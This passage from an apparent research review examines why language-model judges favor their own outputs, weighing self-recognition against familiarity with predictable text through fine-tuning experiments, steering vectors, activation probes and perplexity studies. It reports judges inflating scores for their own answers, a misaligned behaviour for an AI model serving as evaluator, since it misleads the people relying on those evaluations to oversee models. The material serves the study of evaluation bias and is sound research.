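The other three tasks show that practice at comparing summaries doesn't by itself make a judge favor its own. After GPT-3.5 was trained on length or vowels in CNN/DailyMail, its preference for its own summaries on that dataset fell from 0.431 to below 0.2.

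They also help rule out greater decisiveness as the explanation. Training made GPT-3.5 more confident, and a judge that slightly favored its own summaries would score higher on both questions just by choosing them more firmly. Before training, GPT-3.5's preference on XSUM depended on the order of the summaries in 57.8% of pairs. Training on its own XSUM summaries cut this to 9.4%, and training on XSUM vowels cut it to 6.1%. But the vowel-trained judge's preference score was only 0.598, against 0.898 for the judge trained on its own text. Decisiveness also can't explain the rise on CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-3.5 favored other summaries over its own before training.

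A habit of picking the longer summary could also affect both recognition and preference, and it is harder to exclude. On CNN/DailyMail, the length-trained judge scored 0.169 for recognition and 0.188 for preference. A judge that couldn't tell the summaries apart would score 0.5 for recognition, so this one was consistently claiming the wrong summaries as its own. The simplest explanation is that it had learned to pick the longer summary whatever the question, and that GPT-3.5's own summaries were usually shorter.

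The judges plausibly treated the recognition and preference questions alike because the prompts are so similar. The training and test prompts all show an article and two summaries and ask for "1" or "2", so little changes except the question. Across the 12 GPT-3.5 results for length, vowels and readability, the recognition and preference scores differ by only 0.02 on average, so these judges gave nearly the same answers to "which did you write?" and "which do you prefer?"

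The judge trained on its own text may have done the same. It learned to pick GPT-3.5's summary when asked who wrote it, and may have kept picking that summary when asked which was better. That would explain why its two scores on XSUM, 0.896 and 0.898, are so close. This carry-over would produce the straight line even if the judge's judgments of authorship had no influence on its judgments of quality.

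The length result could instead support the recognition explanation, because the length-trained judge may have misidentified the longer summaries as its own and preferred them for that reason. The pairwise scores fit both accounts equally well.

### Scoring one summary at a time

Individual scoring makes carry-over less likely, because there is no pair to choose from. Panickssery and colleagues also tested the pairwise-trained models in this format. To measure recognition, they asked the judge whether it wrote each summary, then compared its probabilities of "yes" for the two summaries in the same way as its ratings. The table shows results for GPT-3.5 after training on 500 examples from the dataset used to test it.

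| Rival summary by | Recognition, XSUM | Rating, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Rating, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.519 | 0.527 | 0.721 | 0.494 |
| Llama 2 | 0.582 | 0.581 | 0.723 | 0.512 |
| Claude 2 | 0.597 | 0.598 | 0.806 | 0.538 |
| Human writer | 0.778 | 0.753 | 0.888 | 0.625 |

Before training, all of these scores were between 0.49 and 0.53, except for a recognition score of 0.581 against human writers on XSUM. (The paper's caption for the CNN/DailyMail ratings calls them recognition scores, apparently by mistake.)

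On XSUM, the ratings rose along with recognition. This is better evidence for the recognition explanation than the pairwise results, because a habit of picking one of two summaries can't directly raise the rating of a summary rated on its own. Claude 2 is a useful case because none of its summaries were in the training examples.

On CNN/DailyMail, the link between self-recognition and self-preference mostly disappears. GPT-3.5 became much better at telling its own summaries from GPT-4's, with its recognition score rising from 0.493 to 0.721, but it still rated GPT-4's slightly higher. Its rating score against human writers rose to 0.625, but the readability-trained model reached 0.579 without any training in recognition. In pairwise comparison, the same judge had a preference score of 0.970. Because this preference nearly vanishes when the judge reads one summary at a time, it looks more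 like carry-over than favoritism toward text the judge recognizes.

### The check against reverse causation

Panickssery and colleagues also considered whether the causation might run the other way, with a judge recognizing its own summaries because those summaries are better. They had judges compare new summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the original models. Training had not made the models better writers, since the average preference for the fine-tuned models' summaries was 0.46, slightly below even, and the preference exceeded 0.51 in only 22% of judge-dataset combinations.

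This check doesn't show whether self-recognition causes self-preference or the reverse. The main test of the judges used summaries written before the training, so the training could not have changed their quality. A judge could still identify its own summary by picking the one it prefers. A more direct test would train a judge to favor its own summaries when rating quality, then measure whether it also labels them as its own more often.

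The average of 0.46 leaves out runs in which training damaged the model's writing. In an early version of the paper, Panickssery and colleagues mention summaries made up only of the characters "1" and "2". This damage matters for the familiarity explanation because it shows that training could change the probabilities a model assigns to text. Training may therefore also have changed the perplexity of the test summaries, which the researchers did not measure.

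"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" notes that the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. It says that proof would require tools for studying the inside of a model that did not yet exist.

### A follow-up with newer models

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, repeated the training with Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B. They tested whether a model that learns to recognize its own text in one format can also recognize it in others. Some models learned from pairs of texts and some from single texts. Depending on the run, the texts appeared either in the user's message or as the model's own earlier replies. They came from general conversation, article summaries, sensitive questions or programming tasks. Each run used 100 examples from one of these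 areas, 80 of them for training.

Recognition usually carried over to formats the model had not trained on, but by very different amounts. For models trained on conversation in other formats, average accuracy in the pairwise format with texts in the user's message rose by 0.56 for Qwen, 0.07 for Llama and 0.02 for GPT-OSS. Transfer between subjects was less consistent. After pairwise training on other subjects, Qwen's accuracy rose by 0.33 on programming but fell by 0.28 on sensitive questions.

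Self-preference rose too. When asked which of two answers was better, the trained models chose their own more often, by an average of 0.47 for Qwen, 0.31 for Llama and 0.05 for GPT-OSS. When the models judged whether a single answer met their standards, the median rise across all runs was only 0.07. Carry-over could explain at least part of this difference, as in the 2024 experiment.

In a further test, which differed more from the training format, St. Amand and colleagues had each judge rank its own answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions alongside those of the other models. The judge's own answers came from its original, untrained version, so the training could not affect their quality. After pairwise training on conversation, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher, and Qwen 0.45 places higher. Training on single texts gave smaller gains of 0.14 and 0.37, respectively.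 Other kinds of training had weaker and less consistent effects, and Llama ranked its own answers lower in five of seven conditions.

Ranking several answers differs from choosing between "1" and "2", so a habit of giving the same reply can't explain these gains. But the judge may have learned to spot a certain style and then treated answers in that style as the right ones in any comparison.

St. Amand and colleagues tested whether authorship matters by training judges to claim another model's text as their own. They argue that a judge's preference should follow the new target if it depends on authorship, but not if the training only sharpened the judge's sense of style. After GPT-OSS learned to claim Qwen's text, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. After Qwen learned to claim the text of the larger GPT-OSS 120B, it ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher.

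The result rules out a general improvement in telling styles apart, which would not explain why GPT-OSS favored Qwen's answers in particular. Carry-over remains possible, since GPT-OSS had learned both to pick out Qwen's style and to choose the text that had it. The experiment lacks a control judge that learns to identify Qwen's text *as Qwen's*. If this judge also came to favor Qwen's answers more, the effect could be explained without the judge claiming authorship. The length-trained judges of 2024 suggest that this could happen, because they came to prefer the kind of text they had learned to pick without learning to call it their own.

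The study also doesn't include models trained on unrelated tasks, such as tasks involving length, for comparison, and it doesn't control for the length or correctness of the answers. It doesn't show whether the new rankings are less accurate, either. A judge that moves its own answer up a place could be correcting an earlier mistake.

### From trained judges to untrained ones

Together, the two studies support the claim that training a judge to recognize its own text can make it favor that text. The XSUM ratings and the AlpacaEval rankings are the best evidence, since the judge doesn't have to pick one of two texts in either. It remains unclear how much of the effect depends on the judge believing that it wrote the text.

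Even if a perfect experiment showed that training a judge to recognize its own text increases its self-preference, recognition might not be what causes the bias in ordinary judges. The experiment gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 an ability they mostly lacked, since they hardly recognized their own summaries before training. It did not train GPT-4, which already showed both self-recognition and self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* later re-tested untrained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on these datasets and found no positive self-preference remaining, although its substitute summaries were a poor match. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a review of measurements made since 2024, describes self-preference as a small effect that varies between judges and depends largely on style.

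St. Amand and colleagues point out that because self-recognition transfers so readily, a model might acquire it by accident while its developers train it on related tasks. This could increase its self-preference as a judge.

### Steering a judge's verdicts

Researchers can also change a judge's behavior without retraining it, through a method called steering. As a model reads a text, each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations. If a vector reliably changes a behavior, the model's activations probably contain a direction connected with that behavior.

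In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested steering vectors on Llama 3.1 8B as it compared its own XSUM summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models also voted on which summary was better, and the researchers used those votes to sort the judge's into unjustified votes for its own summary, justified votes for its own, and correct votes for the rival's. They built one kind of vector by averaging the difference in activations between biased and unbiased verdicts. They built another by optimization, adjusting the vector until the judge gave the verdicts they wanted. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the judge on the other models' votes. The table shows how many votes each method changed when the prompt did not reveal who wrote each summary.

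| Method | Unjustified votes for own summary | Justified votes for own summary | Correct votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimized vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The 97% is less impressive than it seems, because a judge that always voted for the rival would change 100% of the unjustified votes. It would also change all of the justified votes for its own summary and none of the correct votes for the rival. The averaged vector comes fairly close to this, so it seems to turn the judge against its own summaries whether they are good or bad. The optimized vector changes fewer of the justified votes, but it also changes half of the correct votes for the rival. Fine-tuning corrected only about half of the unjustified votes but changed far fewer correct ones. A warning about self-preference in the prompt corrected none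 of the unjustified votes.

The label "unjustified" is also doubtful. People agreed with the three models' votes in only 43.8% of the cases labeled unjustified, compared with 80.2% overall. In most of the "unjustified" cases, people sided with the judge's original choice, so a vector that reversed it made the verdict worse by their standard.

Barzdukas and colleagues show that applying steering vectors inside an untrained judge can make it favor its own text less. But they built the vectors from verdicts about quality and did not measure recognition, so the vectors could act on familiarity, recognition or some other difference between the two summaries.

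Ackerman and Panickssery had already found a vector for authorship in the similar Llama 3 8B. Adding it made the model label texts it hadn't written as its own, and removing it cut such labels from about 50% to under 30%. Adding the vector only to the words of one text in a pair could change which text the model labeled as its own. They used the vector for questions about authorship rather than quality.

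Combining the two approaches would test the recognition explanation more directly. An experimenter could add the authorship vector to a rival's summary without changing its wording, then ask an untrained judge which summary is better. If the explanation is right, the rival's score should rise, and removing the vector while the judge compares its own summary with a rival's should reduce its self-preference.

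The vector would need checking first, because it may represent more than authorship. Ackerman and Panickssery found that cheerful, conversational texts activated it most, while unpleasant or highly technical texts pushed it in the opposite direction. Adding the vector to a summary might raise the judge's score for that summary without making the judge more likely to identify the text as its own.

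## How well models recognize their own text, and by what cues

The recognition explanation applies to ordinary judges only if they can recognize their own text without special training. In the 2024 experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 could do so fairly well, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 hardly could. Later studies of models without this training reached opposite conclusions, largely because they used different tests.

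### Picking the best answer and naming the author

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models with "security questions", an idea borrowed from identity checks on people. One model writes a question, several models answer it, and each then tries to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. Some models were right more than 90% of the time on particular questions. But at most five models scored above 70% on any one question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

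The models tended to pick whichever answer seemed best. Claude Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude Opus's only about 30% of the time, so both usually picked Opus's answer. We would expect this if both were looking for the better answer and GPT-3.5 was worse at finding it.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on two sets of 1,000 texts, one with texts of about 100 words and the other about 500. Each model had written a tenth of each set. Asked to pick a text's author from a list of all ten, the models were right 10–11% of the time, about as often as by guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves.

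A judge can favor its own text without being able to name itself, so this test is stricter than the recognition explanation requires. GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as the name of a model that didn't exist yet, and GLM-4.5 called itself Claude half the time when asked who it was. GPT-5 also attributed one text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely". The phrase was a real stylistic cue, but for Gemini, which wrote the text and used the phrase more than any other model.

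Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written a given text, which avoids the problem of names. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, below the 90% that a model would get by always answering no. But a model with some ability to recognize its own text could also score below 90%. If it answered yes for 40% of its own texts and 15% of the others, its accuracy would be 80.5%, even though it would be more than twice as likely to answer yes for a text it wrote.

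Bai and colleagues instead attribute the answers to general habits of claiming or denying authorship, whatever the text. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost always denied authorship, while GLM claimed nearly half of all the texts. Some of the denials may have reflected caution, since GPT-5's reasoning was that it shouldn't claim a text without being certain. The researchers conclude that self-recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference, and that familiar style is a more plausible one. This conclusion assumes that authorship can affect a judge's verdicts only if the judge can report whether it wrote the text.

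The failure to name authors may also be specific to 2025 models. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports in its title that newer models can name them.

### How the test changes the result

St. Amand and colleagues also tested up to 21 untrained models, using the same four kinds of text and formats as in their training runs. Median accuracy was higher when models compared two texts than when they judged one. It was also higher when the texts appeared in the user's message, as they normally do for a judge, than when they appeared as the model's own earlier replies.

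In pairwise comparisons with the texts in the user's message, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified their own text about 80% of the time or more on all four tasks. Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below 50% on several tasks, so they distinguished the texts but usually chose the wrong one as their own.

On single texts, most models scored close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to eighth and Qwen 3.0 80B from third to twelfth, although GPT-4.1 did well on all four tasks. A model that sees two texts has more evidence and can compare them directly. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), Leinonen and Denny found that GPT-4o's ability to detect its own text varied with the framing of the prompt, the length of the response and instructions about style.

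The studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Some strong models can pick out their own text from a pair, but far fewer can reliably identify it when shown a single text. This matters for the recognition explanation because judges also favor their own outputs when scoring them one at a time, where recognition without training is weakest.

### The quality heuristic

The quality heuristic can make a judge look accurate at recognizing its own text in a pairwise test. Suppose a judge always picks the better of two texts, both when asked which one it wrote and when asked which one it prefers. Against a weak rival, its own answer is better in 80% of pairs, so it scores 80% on both recognition and self-preference. Against a strong rival, its own answer is better in 30% of pairs, so it scores 30% on both. The two scores then correlate perfectly across rivals, even though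 the judge never recognizes its own writing.

St. Amand and colleagues report similar results. In pairwise comparison, a linear fit between the two scores explained 61% to 89% of the variation, depending on the task. On single texts it explained 4% to 75%, though scores that bunch around 50% would weaken any correlation.

The researchers also compared recognition with scores from Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes. A judge's pairwise accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points its Arena score was above its rival's. They used a fitted line to estimate each judge's accuracy against a rival with the same score. The table gives some of these estimates, compared with 50% for chance.

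| Judge | Pairwise, in user's message | Single text, in user's message | Pairwise, as earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.2% | 52.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% | 51.3% |
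| Average of all judges | 59.9% | 54.0% | 59.8% |

Of the 23 judges shown pairs of texts in the user's message, 17 recognized their own text at rates clearly above chance. St. Amand and colleagues conclude that the quality heuristic is only part of the explanation. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B is less certain than most because it had the lowest Arena score of any judge, so the line has to be extrapolated to a rival weaker than any it faced.

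The larger problem is that Arena scores measure people's preferences, not the judge's. A judge might rate its own answer higher than people do because it favors the familiar style. If it then claims to have written whichever answer it rates higher, it will score above chance against an equally ranked rival without recognizing its own writing. Self-preference would then produce the apparent recognition, the reverse of what the recognition explanation proposes. To rule this out, researchers would need pairs that the judge itself rates as equally good.

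### The authorship direction in Llama 3

Ackerman and Panickssery studied which cues a model uses when it identifies a text as its own. They first tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on summaries and on continuations of existing texts. In pairwise comparisons, the model seemed to recognize its own text well, but that text was often longer than the alternative. After the researchers trimmed the texts to equal length, the model mostly lost its ability to distinguish its own writing from that of other chat models, though it could still distinguish it from human writing.

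When shown one text at a time, the Llama chat model told its own writing from human writing better than chance on three of four datasets, with accuracies of 57.2%, 61.0% and 65.8%. The base model, which has not had the later training that produces a chat assistant, scored between 48.5% and 50.3%. The researchers conclude that the chat model learned what its own writing is like during that later training.

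To find the authorship vector, the researchers took 734 pairs of Llama and human texts that the model had labeled correctly with high confidence. They retested the model on these pairs in a multiple-choice format and kept the 290 it still got right. They averaged the difference in activations between the model's texts and the human ones, then removed components linked to simple answers such as "yes" or "A" and to words such as "I" and "he".

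Adding the vector at layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim to have written every test text, no matter who wrote it, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any of them. Removing the vector also made the model claim authorship less often. Adding it at layer 16 didn't affect the model's answer to an unrelated question about recognizing a person's name, so the vector doesn't just make the model say yes.

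Although the vector controls the model's answer, it captures little of how the model tells texts apart. When the researchers removed it from the words of the texts, the model became less confident in the correct answer in only 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. Cheerful, conversational prose activates the vector most, and developers train assistants to write that way. A judge that relied on the vector would therefore probably favor text by any chat assistant over text by a person. That preference could not easily explain why a judge favors its own text over another assistant's.

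The model did not seem to rely on perplexity either. Its own continuations had lower perplexity than the human ones in 99% of pairs, so choosing the lower-perplexity text would have been almost always correct. But the size of the difference barely correlated with the model's claims of authorship (−0.04), and the correlation was at most 0.16 in any comparison. In most cases, the model would have done better using perplexity alone.

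### Information in the activations

A model's activations can contain information about authorship that its answers don't reflect. *LLM Self-Recognition* tested this with one- or two-sentence summaries of 8,192 BBC articles. The researchers averaged a model's activations over each summary and trained a simple classifier to separate the model's summaries from human ones. They compared the classifier with a baseline that used only the model's perplexity.

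The table shows the percentage chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen summary by the model as more likely to be the model's than a randomly chosen human-written one. Random guessing would score 50.

| Model | Perplexity, no prompt | Activations, no prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.3 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.5 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
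| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.9 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Without the prompt, perplexity doesn't help tell the texts apart for the Llama models, and it is misleading for Ministral, which assigns lower perplexity to the human summary in about 68% of random pairings. The researchers suggest that Ministral's training data may have included some of the human summaries. The activations still separate the texts almost perfectly, so they must contain information that perplexity lacks.

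When the prompt is included, however, perplexity works almost as well. A judge usually sees the article along with the summary, so the extra information would often add little, at least when the competing summary was written by a human.

The classifier also isn't specific to the model's own text. When trained on Llama-3.1-8B, it distinguished that model's summaries from human ones with 98.0% accuracy and Ministral's from human ones with 98.7%, so it had mostly learned to detect text written by a language model. The classifier trained on Ministral was more selective, and its accuracy fell to between 77% and 81% on summaries by Llama models.

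Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, compared models' answers about authorship with the information in their activations. They showed three models, each with about eight billion parameters, one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. Average accuracy was 39.4% for Qwen, 48.7% for Llama and 48.8% for a DeepSeek model. The researchers then used labeled examples to find which patterns in the final layer were associated with each model's own texts and which with other texts. They classified each new text by these patterns and edited the activations to produce the matching answer. Accuracy rose to 83.3%, 66.2% and 88.0%, respectively.

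The information was therefore present, but the models weren't using it to answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it is lost when the model turns its activations into probabilities for the next word. Training may also have failed to teach the models to connect this information with the question, which would fit how quickly fine-tuning improves recognition.

A classifier that can identify a model's text doesn't show that a judge uses authorship when it grades. The classifier learns from labeled examples of the model's text, which an ordinary judge never gets. The information the classifier uses could still influence the judge, even if the judge can't report it.

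### Lower entropy after self-written text

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for signs of recognition without asking models which text was theirs. They had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, then measured the entropy of each model's next-word predictions as it read every model's answers. All five had the lowest entropy when reading their own answers.

In models of about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on the model's own text (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). This effect was nearly absent in models of about two billion parameters. The developers of OLMo-3 32B published versions from several stages of training, and the effect was missing from the base model. After training on example conversations, it appeared only when the text was formatted as the assistant's reply. It appeared for text in the user's message, where judges usually read the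 answers they evaluate, only after further training on preferences between answers.

Part of the effect seems to come from surprise. The researchers took a fixed context, added a single word or piece of a word, and measured how the entropy changed. If H is the entropy before the addition, ΔH the change, and S the surprise of the added token, the results roughly followed

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

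The constant a was similar in every condition. On ordinary web text, β was near zero, so the model became more certain only when a token was less surprising than expected. At the start of a chat reply, β was strongly negative, and the model became more certain even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected. Changing the activations that represent surprise also changed the entropy, which supports a causal link between the two.

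The entropy effect is therefore weak evidence that recognition is separate from familiarity. A model that just became more confident after predictable words would show some of the same pattern without identifying the text as its own.

The researchers also tested whether a model can report that a text isn't its own. For example, they asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food but started its reply with "Haggis is". The model often correctly reported that someone else had written the opening. When the researchers changed its stored activations for the question to match the inserted topic, it stopped reporting this in four of five subject areas and rarely did so in the fifth. The part of this change that involved entropy and surprise had no effect by itself, while the rest reproduced the full effect.

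Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that these reports and the drop in entropy have different mechanisms. They suggest that this could explain why Wataoka and colleagues linked self-preference to perplexity while Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity barely predicted claims of authorship. But a judge faces a different task from the model in this experiment, which could compare the opening with a plan it had already formed in the same conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes a similar check against earlier intentions as a possible mechanism for self-recognition. A judge reading an old answer in a new conversation has no record of what it intended, although it could form a new expectation from the question.

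### The same model in different personas

Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on individual one-sentence summaries. In its default role as an assistant, the model put the probability that it had written a summary at 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. It also classified famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence as not its own, even though it could predict their words almost perfectly. Low perplexity therefore isn't enough for the model to identify a text as its own.

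The same model then wrote summaries under instructions to play characters such as a pirate or a librarian. Back in its default role, it gave the librarian's summaries a 0.89 probability of being its own, but the pirate's only 0.05. The same network wrote all of these summaries, so the model recognizes something closer to its usual assistant voice than to everything it has written. If a judge prefers its own answers because it recognizes them, that preference should weaken or disappear when instructions make those answers sound unusual.

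The more the default assistant's entropy on a summary exceeded that of the persona that wrote it, the less likely the assistant was to claim the summary as its own (a correlation of −0.81 across 22 personas). When the model judged authorship while playing a distinctive persona, a better predictor was the text's predictability in that persona relative to the default role. The model tended to claim texts that it found more predictable in the persona. Predictability in the persona alone predicted its claims less well.

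Asvin G. also changed activations along a direction linked to entropy. Pushing them toward low entropy made the model label nearly every summary as its own, including those written by humans, while pushing them toward high entropy made it reject nearly all of them. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that reports about inserted text don't depend on entropy or surprise. Both results could be right because the tasks differ, but the claim that explicit recognition has nothing to do with predictability is too strong.

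The change also worked best when applied to the words before the summary. Applying it only to the summary, in either direction, made the model less likely to claim its own text. The direction may therefore affect how readily the model claims texts in general more than how it processes that particular text.

### Predictable compared with what?

These results rule out the simplest link between the two explanations, that a judge recognizes its own text just because the text has low perplexity. Recognition could still depend on *relative* predictability, meaning how much more likely the judge is to produce the text than another writer is, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio.

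In an invented example, a judge model reads two texts of 30 tokens each. The first is a famous quotation, with an average surprisal of 0.1 nats per token for both the judge and any other model. Its perplexity is only about 1.1, but it gives no clue to who produced it. The second is the judge's own summary, with an average surprisal of 0.6 nats per token for the judge and 1.0 for another model. Its perplexity for the judge is higher, about 1.8, but the difference of 0.4 nats per token between the two models adds up to 12 nats over the whole text, making it about 160,000 times more probable under the judge than under the other model.

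Asvin G. suggests that the model makes a comparison like this, with its default assistant voice as the standard. The idea is speculative and works best for the distinctive personas. An ordinary judge already uses the default voice, and the experiments found no fixed standard that it compares itself with.

If recognition does work this way, the two explanations differ on text that is easy for every model to predict, such as conventional prose in a common format. A judge should favor such text under the familiarity explanation, but under the recognition explanation its predictability should give it no advantage, because any model could have written it. The explanations are harder to separate when a text is predictable only to the judge, since it is then both familiar and recognizable.

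## Evidence that judges favor text they find predictable

According to the familiarity explanation, a judge overrates predictable text no matter who wrote it, so researchers can test the explanation on text the judge didn't write, as the earliest experiments did.

### Scores for text by other writers

In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) looked for "likelihood bias", a judge's tendency to score probable text higher than people do. They used two existing human-rated datasets from 2020, one with 2,846 English descriptions of database entries and the other with 4,221 corrections of ungrammatical sentences. Neither judge (GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 13B) existed in 2020, so neither wrote any of the texts.

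The researchers put the judge's scores and the human scores on the same scale and subtracted the human score from the judge's, so a positive difference means that the judge scored the text higher than people did. They then calculated the rank correlation between this difference and the log-probability of the text. A correlation of 0 means no likelihood bias, and 1 means that the difference always increases with the text's probability. On the database descriptions, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2. On the grammar corrections, it was 0.43 and 0.21.

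Subtracting the human score roughly controls for quality, since people should also give higher scores to probable texts if those texts are better. The results for separate criteria also suggest that quality doesn't fully explain the bias. A probable sentence is usually fluent, but its probability is a weaker sign of whether it covers all the data. Yet GPT-3.5's bias was lower for fluency (0.26) than for data coverage (0.40) or relevance (0.43).

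However, the researchers couldn't get GPT-3.5's probabilities for these texts, so they used Llama 2's instead. The texts GPT-3.5 scored too highly were therefore those that tended to be more probable under another model. This suggests that GPT-3.5 favors conventional text, but it is weaker evidence that it favors text familiar to GPT-3.5 in particular. Only the latter would help explain why each judge favors its own text. The measure also uses the probability of the whole text, which falls with every added token, so a judge that scored short texts too highly would appear to have likelihood bias.

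Ohi and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias. They replaced the eight randomly chosen examples in the original prompts with eight on which the judge had been especially biased, along with the human scores. On the database descriptions, Llama 2's bias fell from 0.17 to 0.02, and its correlation with human scores rose from 0.40 to 0.46. We would expect this if rewarding probable text had been making its scores worse. But GPT-3.5's correlation with human scores rose more, from 0.48 to 0.58, although its bias fell only from 0.38 to 0.32. The examples must have helped GPT-3.5 in some other way too.

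Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4. They used 100 news articles, each with summaries by 16 older models, which experts had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. GPT-4 rated the same summaries. The table shows the average perplexity of the summaries that received each coherence rating, and of the articles they summarized. (GPT-4 gave no summary a 1.)

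| Coherence rating | Summary perplexity, by GPT-4's rating | Summary perplexity, by experts' rating | Article perplexity, by GPT-4's rating | Article perplexity, by experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Average perplexity is 2.81 lower for summaries GPT-4 rated 5 than for those it rated 2, but the same difference is only 0.44 for the experts' ratings. Part of this contrast could come from how GPT-4 uses the scale. If it gives far fewer 5s than the experts do, the summaries it rates 5 are a more select group, and their average perplexity could be lower even if predictability affected GPT-4 and the experts equally. GPT-4 did rate factual consistency more harshly than the experts, who gave most summaries a 4 or 5 on it.

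The results in the article columns are harder to explain as judgments of quality. GPT-4 gave higher ratings to summaries of predictable articles, although it was supposed to rate only the summaries. The experts' ratings show no such trend. A summary that copies wording from a predictable article will also be predictable, which might explain some of the trend. Articles that resemble GPT-4's training data may also be easier for it to process, which could lead it to identify fewer faults in their summaries.

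Stureborg and colleagues propose treating self-preference as part of a wider "familiarity bias". They measured perplexity with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, so their study has the same gap as the GPT-3.5 results above. Neither study includes text written by the judge itself.

### The Chatbot Arena study

Wataoka and colleagues added the judge's own answers to the comparison. They used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer or a tie. The eight judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and six open models (Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B, Koala-13B, oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b). All eight had answered questions on the site, so the dataset already contained human votes on their answers. Each judge explained its verdict before choosing an answer. The researchers then used the probabilities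 it gave to "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the answers.

To measure self-preference, they borrowed a definition of fairness called equal opportunity. A lender's model satisfies it if the model approves the same share of creditworthy applicants from two groups. Here the two groups are the judge's own answers and its rivals' answers, and the human vote decides which answer deserves to win:

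$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people pick own}) - P(\text{judge picks rival} \mid \text{people pick rival})$$

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the comparisons where they preferred its answer (1,852 of 1,960), but in only 42.4% of those where they preferred the rival's (118 of 278). This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also showed clear self-preference. The other five judges had gaps fairly close to zero, and three of them (oasst-pythia, dolly and stablelm) had negative gaps.

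The researchers then calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair and grouped the pairs by the size of this difference. In each group, they compared how often the judge picked answer A with how often people did. If the judge overvalues predictable text, its choices should depend more strongly on the difference in perplexity than people's choices do. This was true of both Vicuna models, Koala and oasst-pythia.

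They then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that didn't. If authorship had an effect of its own, a judge should pick its own answer more often than another model's answer with the same advantage in perplexity. The two rates were similar for the same four judges, but not for dolly and stablelm, which had the least clear preference for low perplexity. All six judges gave lower average perplexity to their own answers than to other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that perplexity is the essence of the bias.

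To include stronger models, they also had several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models judge the existing answers. All these models' verdicts depended more on perplexity than people's did. The Llama judges had written none of the answers, so this result supports a general preference for predictable text but doesn't test whether that preference explains self-preference.

### Does perplexity explain the Arena results?

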